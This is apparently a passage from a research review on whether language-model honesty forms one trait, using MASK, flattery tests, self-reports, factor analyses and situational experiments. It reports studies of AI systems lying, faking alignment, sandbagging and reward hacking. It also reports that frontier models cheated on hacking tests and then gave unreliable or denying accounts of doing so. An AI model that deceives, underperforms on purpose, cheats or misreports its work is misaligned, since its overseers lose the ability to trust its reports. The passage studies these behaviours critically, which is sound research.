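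Capability probably does not explain the negative correlation between faking and lying. In the faking study, the correlation between a model's faking rate and its general capability was 0.21 across 41 models, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Lying on MASK rose with compute, with a correlation of about 0.60. Taken at face value, these two correlations would by themselves produce a positive correlation of about 0.13 between faking and lying, but the observed correlation is negative.

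The relation between capability and MASK honesty may depend on which models researchers choose. Very small models such as Llama 3.2 1B can score well mostly through evasion, which could account for part of the −0.60 correlation. A later, informal comparison measured capability by test results instead of training compute and found positive correlations with MASK honesty. The correlation was 0.52 for ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) and 0.47 for LiveBench (a broad mix of tasks), but only 0.15 for Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), with an interval that included zero. Each correlation was based on 24 to 28 models.

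These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier one, since training compute and test scores are different measures and the groups of models differed. Among leading models, the most capable may come from the developers who put the most effort into training against lying. In a group ranging from tiny to large models, the evasiveness of the tiny ones may matter more. A raw correlation between two honesty tests is hard to interpret unless the researchers report how each test relates to capability in the same models.

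### Flattery and calibration

Studies that look at flattery alongside other forms of dishonesty often compare answers instead of models. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an LLM judge scored 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models for flattery and for untruthfulness. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.40, so answers the judge rated as more flattering also tended to be rated less truthful. Because this correlation is across answers, it doesn't show whether models that flatter more also lie more.

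Even as a finding about answers, the result is weak. The same judge gave both scores at once, so a bad impression of an answer on one measure could have affected its score on the other. The judge also gave 94% of the answers the best possible truthfulness score, so the correlation depends on the other 6%. The two measures also partly overlap, because an answer that endorses a user's false claim is both flattering and untrue.

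Calibration is the match between how confident a model sounds and how often it is right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) compares it across 14 models with restraint, which is holding back when the model does not know. The correlations suggest that calibration measures something restraint does not, but the paper notes that 14 models are too few to establish that the two are independent. With that many models, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in either direction to be statistically significant. The two scores are also defined partly by the same behaviour, so some correlation would be expected even without a common trait.

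None of these comparisons covers whether models falsely claim to have finished work, which matters a lot to someone who relies on a model to write software. A low rate of lying on MASK is therefore a poor reason to trust a model's report that its program passed every test.

### Asking models about themselves

Questionnaires would make it easy to compare many models on many traits, but models' descriptions of themselves are only weakly related to their behavior. This is true even on subjects where they have no clear reason to lie, so the problem is broader than the risk that a dishonest model will lie in its answers.

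In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits typical of language models, such as agreeing too readily or refusing too often. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were highly consistent and fell into five groups, including deference, guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same five qualities. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09 (interval −0.07 to 0.18).

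Noise in the human ratings does not explain the gap. Raters were most reliable on guardedness (0.62), where the correlation with self-description was −0.14, and correcting for unreliability changed it only to −0.18. Verbosity was a partial exception. The reliability of its ratings was only 0.31, so the correction raised its correlation from 0.40 to 0.71, but the interval around the uncorrected figure included zero.

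Contreras also found that models' self-descriptions of their responsiveness correlated 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) and came from one of several tests. If it holds up, the self-descriptions and the LLM ratings may both reflect a notion of a good assistant that is common to language models, which could make a questionnaire look valid when it is not. Scores on two honesty tests that use the same LLM judge could likewise correlate more strongly than the behaviours they are meant to measure.

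*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well twelve models could predict their own behavior on nine evaluations, including MASK and a test of flattery. The flattery test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The models predicted their own rates in different conditions, such as different school and university subjects. The average correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.08 on MASK and 0.03 on flattery. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject.

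Showing the models the exact test questions raised the average correlation across all nine evaluations from 0.04 to 0.24. But the predictions were at least as good, at 0.28, when Blandfort and Pawar showed them the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. The models seemed to draw on general knowledge of how AI systems behave, with a bias in their own favour. On harmful behaviours, their predictions were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

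Questionnaires can even create the appearance of a trait. A personality questionnaire might include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person will agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who tends to agree with any statement will agree with both. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) uses this contrast to separate traits from habits of answering. In its model, the covariance between a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of item equals the variance due to the habit minus the variance due to the trait. The correlation is therefore negative when the trait matters more and positive when the habit does.

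For five personality traits, the correlations between answers to oppositely worded items ran from −0.69 to −0.82 among nearly 21,000 people, but from 0.61 to 0.81 among 56 language models. Meyer and colleagues estimated that habits of answering accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% in people. These habits were weaker in more capable models but still present. If every item on an honesty questionnaire were worded in the same direction, such models would appear to have a very consistent level of honesty, whatever they did in practice.

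Tests of behaviour could have a similar flaw. Evasion raises a model's honesty score on MASK, and refusal lowers its faking rate. If models differ mainly in how readily they evade or refuse, their scores on the two tests could correlate even if they are all equally willing to lie. A test can separate willingness to lie from the tendency to evade or refuse by including cases where saying less is misleading, such as a report on finished work that leaves out a failed test.

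## What factor analysis finds across many models

The comparisons between MASK and other tests of deception each used one pair of tests and at most twelve models. Factor analysis takes many tests at once and looks for a few latent factors that could produce all the correlations between them. Three teams published such analyses in 2026. A single factor accounted for most of the differences in behaviour among 24 models from nine developers, but the common factor was much weaker among 13 models from OpenAI alone. In the third analysis, which covered 134 models, truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refuses harmful requests.

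### How the method works

In the simplest case, every language model has some level of a single factor, and its score on each test is

score = loading × factor + remainder

Researchers first standardise the scores, so that each test has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The remainder covers everything else that affects the score, including chance. If the remainders on different tests are unrelated, two tests can correlate only through the factor:

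correlation between A and B = (loading of A) × (loading of B)

Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72, and two with loadings of 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.18. Factor analysis starts with the observed correlations and finds the loadings that best reproduce them.

The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that comes from the factor, so a loading of 0.9 means 81% and a loading of 0.2 means 4%. The average of these squares over all the tests is the "variance explained". Two of the three teams used principal component analysis, a similar method that finds the weighted sum of the scores with the most variance. Its first component serves as the factor. The loadings are slightly higher because the component includes some of each test's own noise, but with many tests the difference is usually small.

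Even random data have a first component, and it can explain a sizable share of the variance when there are few models. Scores from 13 models can vary in at most 12 independent directions, so the average component explains over 8% of the variance in noise, and the largest explains a good deal more. Parallel analysis generates random datasets of the same size and keeps only the components that explain more variance than their random counterparts.

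With two or more factors, different sets of loadings can fit the same data equally well. Suppose that two tests of lying correlate at 0.65 with each other, as do two tests of flattery, and each test of lying correlates at 0.33 with each test of flattery. One solution has a general factor on which all four tests load at 0.7, plus a second factor on which the lying tests load at 0.4 and the flattery tests at −0.4. Another has a lying factor and a flattery factor, each with loadings of 0.81, which correlate with each other at 0.51. Both reproduce the correlations exactly. Moving from one solution to the other is called rotation, and researchers usually rotate until each test loads mainly on one factor, because that makes the factors easier to name. The choice of rotation affects whether honesty looks like one trait with local variations or two related traits.

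### A strong common factor in 24 models

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. Its 904 scenarios cover 37 behaviours in six categories, one of which is honesty. In a typical scenario, a user wants help pitching a subscription business that spends $150 to win each customer and earns back $60. If the model objects, the user points out that WeWork and Uber also lost money, then mentions a co-founder from the start-up programme Y Combinator. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every conversation from 1 to 5.

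The first component explained 60.2% of the variance in the models' scores, and the second only 7.8%. The correlations between behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3% of them were positive. In the parallel analysis, the first component of random data rarely explained more than about 14% of the variance, so these scores clearly share a strong common component.

Petrova and Burden also cite a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978 as a sign that the 37 behaviours measure one thing. But for standardised scores, alpha depends only on the number of tests, k, and their mean correlation, r:

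alpha = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With 37 behaviours and a mean correlation of 0.54, alpha has to be about 0.98. Even 33 tests with a mean correlation of 0.107 would give an alpha of 0.80, which many researchers would regard as good. The high alpha therefore adds nothing to the evidence from the correlations.

These are the loadings in the honesty category:

| Behaviour | What a high score requires | Loading |
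|---|---|---|
| Deception | Refusing to engage in deceptive practices | 0.955 |
| Sycophancy | Not agreeing merely to please the user | 0.885 |
| Honesty | Giving truthful information | 0.873 |
| Deception resistance | Staying truthful under pressure | 0.814 |
| Consistency | Keeping the same position across interactions | 0.710 |
| Lying by omission | Not misleading by selecting information | 0.689 |
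| Evaluation awareness | Behaving properly when aware of being tested | 0.365 |
| Sandbagging | Not underperforming on purpose in tests | 0.232 |

No behaviour had a higher loading than strategic deception (deception for advantage), at 0.963. Petrova and Burden classify it as manipulation. Only self-preservation had a negative loading, −0.113, which is indistinguishable from zero with a sample of 24 models.

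By the product rule, the scores for deception and flattery should correlate at about 0.85 (0.955 × 0.885), and those for flattery and lying by omission at 0.61. The rule works well for at least one pair that can be checked, deception and strategic deception, where it gives 0.92 and the observed correlation was 0.93. These correlations are far stronger than any in the comparisons with MASK.

However, the implied correlation between strategic deception and sandbagging is only about 0.22 (0.963 × 0.232). A model that underperforms on purpose misleads its testers about what it can do, so one would expect a much higher correlation if honesty were one trait.

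A ceiling effect could explain the weak link. If almost all models score near the maximum, the small differences between them are mostly noise, which lowers loadings as it does correlations. Petrova and Burden give sandbagging an average of 4.83 out of 5 but leave it out of their list of behaviours that average above 4.5, so the figure may be an error. The four behaviours on that list have loadings between 0.37 and 0.66. The six hardest behaviours, on which models differ much more, mostly have loadings of 0.80 or higher. The exception is resistance to prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's reply. Models' scores varied widely here too, but the loading was only 0.49, so a ceiling effect can't explain every low loading.

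It is possible to work out how bad the noise would have to be. The observed loading equals the true loading times the square root of the test's reliability. If sandbagging really had the same loading as the behaviour labelled honesty, 0.873, then

reliability = (0.232 / 0.873)² ≈ 0.07

About 93% of the differences between models in their sandbagging scores would have to be noise. That share is extreme but possible when almost all the scores are close to 5. The sample is also small, at 24 models, and the 95% interval around the loading is wide, from about −0.19 to 0.58. The result is therefore weak evidence that sandbagging is a separate habit, and testing whether it is would require harder scenarios.

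The common factor also overlaps with general capability. Petrova and Burden compared it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, for 19 of the models and found a correlation of 0.72. This means capability and the factor share 52% of their variance, though with so few models the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 78%. If that correlation is right and capability affects each behaviour only through the factor, deception and flattery would still correlate at about 0.73 among equally capable models, compared with 0.85 overall. Capability explains some of the agreement between the honesty scores, but probably not most of it.

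### A weaker factor among OpenAI's models

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, using 33 evaluations, some public and some internal to OpenAI. The evaluations covered deception, flattery, factual accuracy, harmful requests, medical advice and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded), but did not include MASK.

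The mean rank correlation between evaluations was only 0.107. Jagadeesh and colleagues shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times to find out what chance would produce. In 95% of the shuffles, the mean correlation fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so 0.107 is well above the range expected by chance. The first component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with a chance range of 15.3% to 20.8%.

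Several tests related to honesty were associated with this component, including both DeceptionBench and an internal test of deception, as well as tests of harmful flattery, factuality and whether models claim real-world experiences. But HealthBench Professional, which tests medical answers, was also associated with it.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then measured capability with science, mathematics and programming tests and removed the part of each evaluation's score that capability predicted. The first component still explained 28.8% of the variance, and internal deception, harmful flattery and factuality still loaded positively on it, but the mean correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.063.

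If every pair of the 33 evaluations correlated at the mean of 0.107, the first component would explain [1 + (32 × 0.107)] / 33, or about 13% of the variance. It actually explains 28.2%, more than twice as much. Some of the excess is noise, which is considerable with only 13 models. The rest probably reflects groups of evaluations that correlate with each other, while others are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Removing capability lowered the mean correlation but left these groups in place, so the component kept its size.

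Some of the groups make sense. Two tests of flattery, one by Anthropic and one internal to OpenAI, correlated strongly, as did two tests of whether a model recognises that it lacks the information to answer. Two public tests of reward hacking did not correlate strongly. Flattery may therefore be a fairly well-defined habit that different tests can detect, however it relates to other forms of dishonesty.

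The component also predicts new results to some extent. Jagadeesh and colleagues left out one evaluation at a time, computed the component from the remaining 32 and used it to rank the models. The ranking's average correlation with the left-out evaluation was 0.288, or 0.165 with capability removed. Both values are above chance, but a correlation of 0.288 explains only about 8% of the variance. Someone choosing among OpenAI's models would therefore learn little about an untested behaviour from existing test results.

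### Truthfulness and refusal in 134 models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used a much larger set of models but only eight benchmarks. Before looking for factors, they estimated each model's level on each benchmark with a method from educational testing. It treats the chance of passing a question as

P(pass) = σ[a × (θ − b)]

where θ is the model's level, b is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The value a, called discrimination, sets how sharply the question separates models. A model one unit above a question's difficulty passes 73% of the time if a is 1 and 95% of the time if a is 3. Questions that barely separate the models then have little influence on the estimates.

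The factor analysis covered the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance and reproduced the correlations poorly. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prefer three, but their checks gave conflicting results on the third. They regard it as firmly established only that at least two are needed.

The first factor is labelled refusal strictness. Three benchmarks of harmful requests load on one end of it, and OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises models for refusing harmless requests, loads on the other. Another factor, contextual harm, combines AdvBench, a further set of harmful requests, with a benchmark of health questions. The factor labelled truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness.

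This has little to do with lying, though it seems to be strong evidence against a general factor. TruthfulQA is the only benchmark of truthfulness among the eight, and it mainly tests what a model knows. The other benchmark on the truthfulness factor is Do-Not-Answer, which rewards models for refusing harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their labels summarise the loadings and are not validated concepts, which is especially true of the truthfulness factor.

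The loadings of a factor that rests on two tests are also hard to estimate. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer correlate at 0.52, and the product of their loadings should equal that correlation, so loadings of 0.72 and 0.72 fit as well as 0.90 and 0.58. Although the factor correlation is only 0.01, models that scored higher on AHB, one of the benchmarks of refusal strictness, tended to score lower on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of −0.56.

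### Why the results differ

| | Petrova and Burden | Jagadeesh and colleagues | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 24, from nine developers | 13, all from OpenAI | 134, from many developers |
| Tests | 37 behaviours in one benchmark | 33 separate evaluations | 8 separate benchmarks |
| Scoring | One LLM judge | Different graders | Different graders, including LLM judges and text matching |
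| Mean correlation | 0.54 | 0.107 | 0.10 |
| Variance explained by one factor | 60.2% | 28.2% | 47% |
| Tests related to honesty | Eight behaviours, plus strategic deception | Several, including deception and flattery | TruthfulQA only |

Using Claude Opus 4.5 to judge all 37 behaviours could inflate the correlations in the Prolific study. If it is biased towards a certain model's writing style, it may score that model slightly too high on every behaviour, and these errors will make the behaviours look related. Averaging over many scenarios cancels random errors but not a consistent bias. If the bias accounted for 10% of the variance in every behaviour, it would add 0.10 to every correlation. To raise the mean correlation from OpenAI's 0.107 to 0.54, it would have to account for over 40% of the variance.

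An effect that large is unlikely. Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rescore about 450 conversations, and their scores correlated with those of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.77 and 0.72. All three judges rated Claude models above the others, by 0.34 to 0.39 points. On 50 conversations that people also rated, human and LLM scores correlated at 0.84. But when people and the judge recorded which specific faults a conversation contained, their agreement was only 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judge may partly be scoring a general impression, which would blur the differences between behaviours. Repeating the factor analysis with a different judge for each behaviour would be a better check.

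Both principal component analyses used small samples, which makes their details unreliable, especially the individual loadings. The small samples do not explain why one study's mean correlation was five times higher than the other's, because each mean is taken over more than 500 pairs of tests.

The similarity between models from the same developer matters more. Mistral's three models had overall scores between 2.92 and 3.16 in the Prolific ranking, while Anthropic's three scored between 4.33 and 4.66. Differences between developers account for about 85% of the variance in the 24 overall scores, compared with about 35% expected if the developer made no difference. The strong common factor therefore comes largely from differences between developers. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training across many behaviours could have produced their result without any underlying unity.

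A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Within a single developer, the variance of the overall scores averages about 24% of the variance in the full sample. If the common factor shrank by that much while everything else stayed the same, the mean correlation would become

(0.54 × 0.24) / [(0.54 × 0.24) + 0.46] ≈ 0.22

That accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 0.54 and OpenAI's 0.107. The true effect may be smaller, because the four OpenAI models in the Prolific sample differed from each other more than most developers' models did. Even so, restricting a study to one company's models would make the common factor look much weaker.

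Shuffling scores at random treats OpenAI's 13 models as unrelated, but they include successive versions of the same product. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that newer models generally do better on their own test of beneficial behaviour. If scores on other evaluations also rose over the same period, they would correlate for that reason alone, and the ranges expected by chance would be too narrow. The common factor, already weak, could therefore be even weaker than it appears.

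The choice of tests also affects the correlations. All 37 of Prolific's behaviours use similar conversations and the same five-point scale, and none measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, so a cautious model can do well on almost all of them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises excessive caution, and it correlated negatively with two of the refusal benchmarks (between −0.67 and −0.77). The mean correlation among the three was −0.18, but it rose to 0.78 when they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard. The mean correlation can therefore be low even when the tests share a strong factor, if a high score on some tests corresponds to a low score on others. This might also be true of OpenAI's evaluations.

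### A general factor or an honesty factor

Even the strong factor in the Prolific study may be better described as general good behaviour than as honesty. Protecting users' privacy had a loading of 0.927 and resisting long-term sabotage one of 0.928, both higher than the loading for flattery or for the behaviour labelled honesty. The average loading in the honesty category was 0.69, below the averages for manipulation, scheming and safety. OpenAI's data support the same interpretation. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared DeceptionBench with seven traits measured in realistic conversations. DeceptionBench correlated most strongly (0.91) with considering what could go wrong when planning, even though truthfulness was one of the seven traits.

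For honesty to be a trait in its own right, tests of honesty would have to agree with each other more closely than general good behaviour can explain. Adding a second factor, on which only the honesty tests load, makes this precise:

correlation between two honesty tests = (product of general loadings) + (product of honesty loadings)

In this model, the correlation between an honesty test and a test of something else is the product of their loadings on the general factor. For two honesty tests, we also add the product of their loadings on the honesty factor. If those honesty loadings were both 0.4, the two tests would correlate 0.16 more than their general loadings imply.

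The published correlations from the Prolific study allow a small check for a separate honesty factor. Deception and strategic deception correlated only 0.01 more than their loadings on the general factor imply. Deception and boundary erosion correlated 0.07 more, even though boundary erosion is about something other than deception. In one boundary erosion scenario, a user starts with innocent questions about passwords and gradually works towards breaking into another person's account. These pairs give no sign of a separate honesty factor, but they are among the five highest of the 666 correlations, so they are not a representative sample.

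The parallel analysis in the Prolific study doesn't rule out a second factor either. It compared every component with pure noise in all 37 behaviours, but the first component explained 60% of the variance, which left only 40% for the others. The second component explains about 20% of that remainder, whereas the first component of random data rarely explained more than about 14% of its total. This comparison is rough because a few behaviours with low loadings account for much of the remaining variance, but it shows that the analysis could have missed a smaller factor, for honesty or for something else.

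Unlike MASK, the Prolific scenarios don't establish what a model believes. A model that helps with the subscription pitch because it has poor judgement about start-ups gets the same low score as one that flatters the user despite knowing the business is hopeless. Good judgement probably also helps in the scenarios about privacy, sabotage and medical advice, so it, rather than honesty, could produce part of the general factor.

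Petrova and Burden suggest that because the behaviours go together, training a model on one of them may improve the others. Their data cannot establish this, but Jagadeesh and colleagues tested it with a training experiment. The factor analyses do support the narrower conclusion that if one company's model deceives less than another's in the Prolific scenarios, it will usually flatter less too. Among models from the same company, good results on one test predict good results on another much less reliably. The Prolific scenarios and scores are public, so other researchers could fit the factor model with a separate honesty factor and repeat the analysis after removing the differences between developers.

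## How one model's honesty changes with the situation

Factor analyses compare models with one another, so they do not detect anything that makes every model lie more at the same time. Separate experiments test whether a single model behaves consistently across situations by changing the kind of pressure, what the model stands to lose by telling the truth, or the character it plays.

### Dividing up the differences

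In the earlier example of models X, Y and Z, each lie rate was the sum of an overall average, a model effect, a test effect and a remainder. More generally, the test effect is a situation effect, and the remainder consists of chance and a combined effect. The combined effect is whatever a particular model does in a particular situation that the model's own average and the situation's average don't predict. Only a combined effect can change the models' order, as in these invented figures:

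| Model | Lies about statistics | Lies about a shortcut it took | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Q | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| R | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Average | 30% | 40% | 35% |

Model P's average and the average for lies about statistics are each 5 points below the overall average. Adding these two effects gives a predicted rate of 25% for P on statistics. The actual rate is 10%, so the combined effect is −15 points. The most honest model in one column is the least honest in the other, and combined effects make up 78% of the variation in the table, measured by squared deviations. Situations make up 13% and models 9%.

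A combined effect can also leave the order unchanged, as it did for X, Y and Z. With only one measurement per cell, researchers can't tell a combined effect from chance, so they have to repeat the measurements.

### Six kinds of pressure

MASK's six types of pressure involve known facts, facts given in the prompt, doubling down on an earlier falsehood, invented statistics, continuations of a false draft, and disinformation. Ren and colleagues found that, averaged over all models, no type accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies. The type of pressure therefore seems to have only a modest effect on how often models lie.

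This average can't show whether models keep their order from one type of pressure to the next, because combined effects cancel out. The column averages for P, Q and R differ by only 10 points, even though the models' order reverses completely. Ren and colleagues report results by type only as averages over models, so their results don't show whether the order holds. Finding out would take little work, since Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a public version of the benchmark, has a setting that selects one type of pressure.

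Newer overall scores put some limits on how much a high-scoring model's honesty can vary across the six types of case. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) scores 18 models, from 45.2% for DeepSeek-V3 to 93.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Code World Model scored about 45% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. If the six types were equally common, a model that lied in 6.5% of all cases could have lied in at most 39% of the cases of any one type. The top-ranked models therefore probably do well on most types. But five of Shanghai AI Lab's 18 models scored between 50% and 55%, and a change in the mix of pressures could easily reorder them.

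A model's overall honesty score is fairly repeatable. Ren and colleagues and Shanghai AI Lab both tested the same versions of eight models, and their honesty scores differ by less than 4 points for seven of them. The eighth, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 76.5% in one evaluation and 56.2% in the other. John Doris calls repeatability in similar situations "stability" and distinguishes it from "consistency", which is behaving the same way across different situations.

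Whether a given model lies depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o's lying rate was 44.5%, and it lied at least once in ten runs on 63.0% of prompts. With a 44.5% chance of lying on every prompt, that second figure would have been 99.7% (1 − 0.555¹⁰). GPT-4o never lied on the remaining 37% of prompts, so it must have lied about 71% of the time on the prompts where it did lie (0.445 / 0.63). Based on these figures, differences between prompts account for at least about 47% of the variance in whether it lied on a given run. Some of that variance doesn't concern honesty, because the model had no belief to contradict on some of the prompts that never produced a lie.

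Attempts to make a model more honest also work better in some situations than in others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its internal activity. Three versions of the method raised Llama 3.3 70B's MASK score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest for known facts and for facts given in the prompt, and smaller for other types of scenario, such as those involving invented statistics. Lies about statistics may have a partly different cause, or the scenarios used to develop the vectors may have been more similar to the factual prompts.

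Some differences between types may come from the scoring. MASK checks one proposition per example, such as whether a church's staff know about rodents in the building. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reports that models often lie about something else or mislead in another way, which MASK doesn't count. This problem was worse for some types than others, and was significant for facts given in the prompt. If models tend to mislead in different ways, the scoring could show a combined effect of model and type even among equally dishonest models.

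### The price of honesty

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for honesty while keeping the rest of the situation fixed. In one dilemma, a manager praises someone for an analysis that a teammate produced, and the model has to choose between correcting the manager and accepting the praise. Telling the truth means losing a raise of $1,000 to $100,000, depending on the version. The researchers wrote a set of such dilemmas and added similar penalties to an existing set.

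They measured the probability that the model gave to each option, either immediately or after it had reasoned in writing. In most of the reasoning tests, they set the length of the reasoning to 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. When models answered immediately, they gave the honest option the higher probability about 80% of the time. The probability of the honest option tended to fall as the cost rose.

Reasoning first made the honest choice more likely in all three families of open models, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3, and longer reasoning generally helped more. It also helped Google's Gemini 3 Flash, although the amount of reasoning made little difference there. Persuasive arguments for honesty don't seem to explain the whole effect. When Gemini 3 Flash read Gemma 3 27B's reasoning, cut off just before the decision, it predicted honest choices with about 97% accuracy but deceptive ones with only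 about 53%, which is close to guessing. Yuan and colleagues repeated the test in each family with the first 1,000 words of reasoning, which sometimes gave the decision away:

| Model | Accuracy for honest choices | Accuracy for deceptive choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 99% | 81% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 93% | 73% |

Yuan and colleagues also found that deceptive choices were fragile. When they reworded a dilemma or had the model reason again, deceptive choices became honest much more often than the reverse. They suggest that honesty occupies a larger and more stable region of a model's internal space. But some of this asymmetry follows from honesty being more common. If two answers to the same prompt are independent draws, then

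(rate of switching from deception to honesty) / (rate of switching from honesty to deception) = (share of honest answers) / (share of deceptive answers)

With 80% honest answers, the ratio is 4, whatever the model's internal structure.

The study also contains evidence that the model and the situation have a combined effect. Yuan and colleagues listed the dilemmas in which reasoning changed each model's choice from deceptive to honest, then compared the lists for each pair of models. The average overlap, the number of dilemmas on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.17. At that overlap, two models that each switched on 100 dilemmas would have only about 29 in common. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the benefit of reasoning depends more on the model than on the dilemma.

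Still, the overlap is probably higher than chance. Only a deceptive choice can become honest, so a model that starts with 20% deceptive choices can switch on at most 20% of the dilemmas. If two such models switched independently, their overlap would be at most 0.2 / (2 − 0.2), or about 0.11. Reasoning apparently tends to make several models switch to honesty on some of the same dilemmas.

The study measures which action a model recommends, not whether it lies to the person it is talking to. Some options labelled deceptive are closer to privacy than to lying. In one dilemma, for example, a pregnant woman considers hiding her pregnancy from a disapproving community.

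The effect of reasoning on honesty is more mixed on MASK. Shanghai AI Lab tested three models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the honesty score of Qwen3-32B from 45.3% to 52.3%, lowered that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 74.2% to 69.0% and barely changed that of Qwen3-8B. Reasoning may work differently on MASK because many of its prompts ask the model to carry out a task, such as writing a press statement, and thinking about the task could make a model better at following dishonest instructions.

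### Cheating and owning up

A model that breaks a rule has a reason to lie about it afterwards, so it is natural to ask whether the two go together. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked at both in tests of hacking skill. These tests ask a model to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while staying within set rules. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, cheating means reaching the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Nobody told the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that each model had 475 runs:

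| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

An LLM judge identified the attempts and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. With 475 runs, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way for GPT-5.4 and 2.4 for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of models with similar rates could be. The models also tended to use different kinds of shortcut, so their ranking might change if a test allowed only one kind.

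When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged it, they often said it was allowed. AISI notes that they may have genuinely misunderstood the rules.

A model's cheating rate doesn't show how honest it is about cheating. By the definition of honesty used here, cheating is not itself a lie, and neither is a sincere but mistaken claim that an action was allowed. A model does lie if it denies an action it knows it took. Suppose one model cheats in 14% of runs and always admits it, while another cheats in 8% and always knowingly denies it. The second model is less honest about cheating, even though it cheats less often.

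The models' written reasoning is of limited help in telling lies from misunderstandings. AISI observed models considering whether an action would be cheating and then taking it anyway. If such a model later said the action was allowed, it would plausibly be lying. But according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the violation in 40% of its cheating cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its own.

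AISI's results show that the same models break rules and report unreliably on having done so, but not that models that cheat more also lie more. Five models from only two developers are too few to establish that correlation. A better test would also ask models about awkward facts from runs in which they followed the rules, such as a failed attempt. If a model reported failures truthfully but denied cheating, its unreliable reporting would be specific to rule-breaking.

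### Playing a character

The role-play experiment by Shah and colleagues, which linked flattery to agreeableness, also shows how much a model's behaviour changes when it has a character to play, because the researchers ran the same prompts with no character assigned. Full agreement with the user scores 1, partial agreement 0.5 and disagreement 0. These are four of the models:

| Model | No character | Average over characters | Standard deviation over characters | Correlation with agreeableness |
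|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.03 | −0.48 |

Playing a character lowered the average score in nine of the 13 models and raised it in three, though only slightly in two of those. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed with everything in both conditions.

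The model and the character it played clearly had a combined effect on flattery. Mistral 7B flattered more than Gemma 3 1B when neither played a character, but much less when both did. Chance can't explain such gaps, because each score without a character is based on 4,950 prompts and each average over characters is based on more than a million answers.

Even so, the differences between models were larger. In the first two columns, excluding Qwen 3 0.6B, about 72% of the variation among the other 12 models' scores came from the model, 9% from the presence of a character and 18% from the combination of the two. The correlation between the two columns is 0.67. Averaging over characters hides some of their influence, but a typical model's score varied by only about 0.09 from one character to another (one standard deviation), compared with about 0.19 between the models' averages.

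All of this concerns flattery about opinions. To test lying, researchers could give models the same characters and run MASK.

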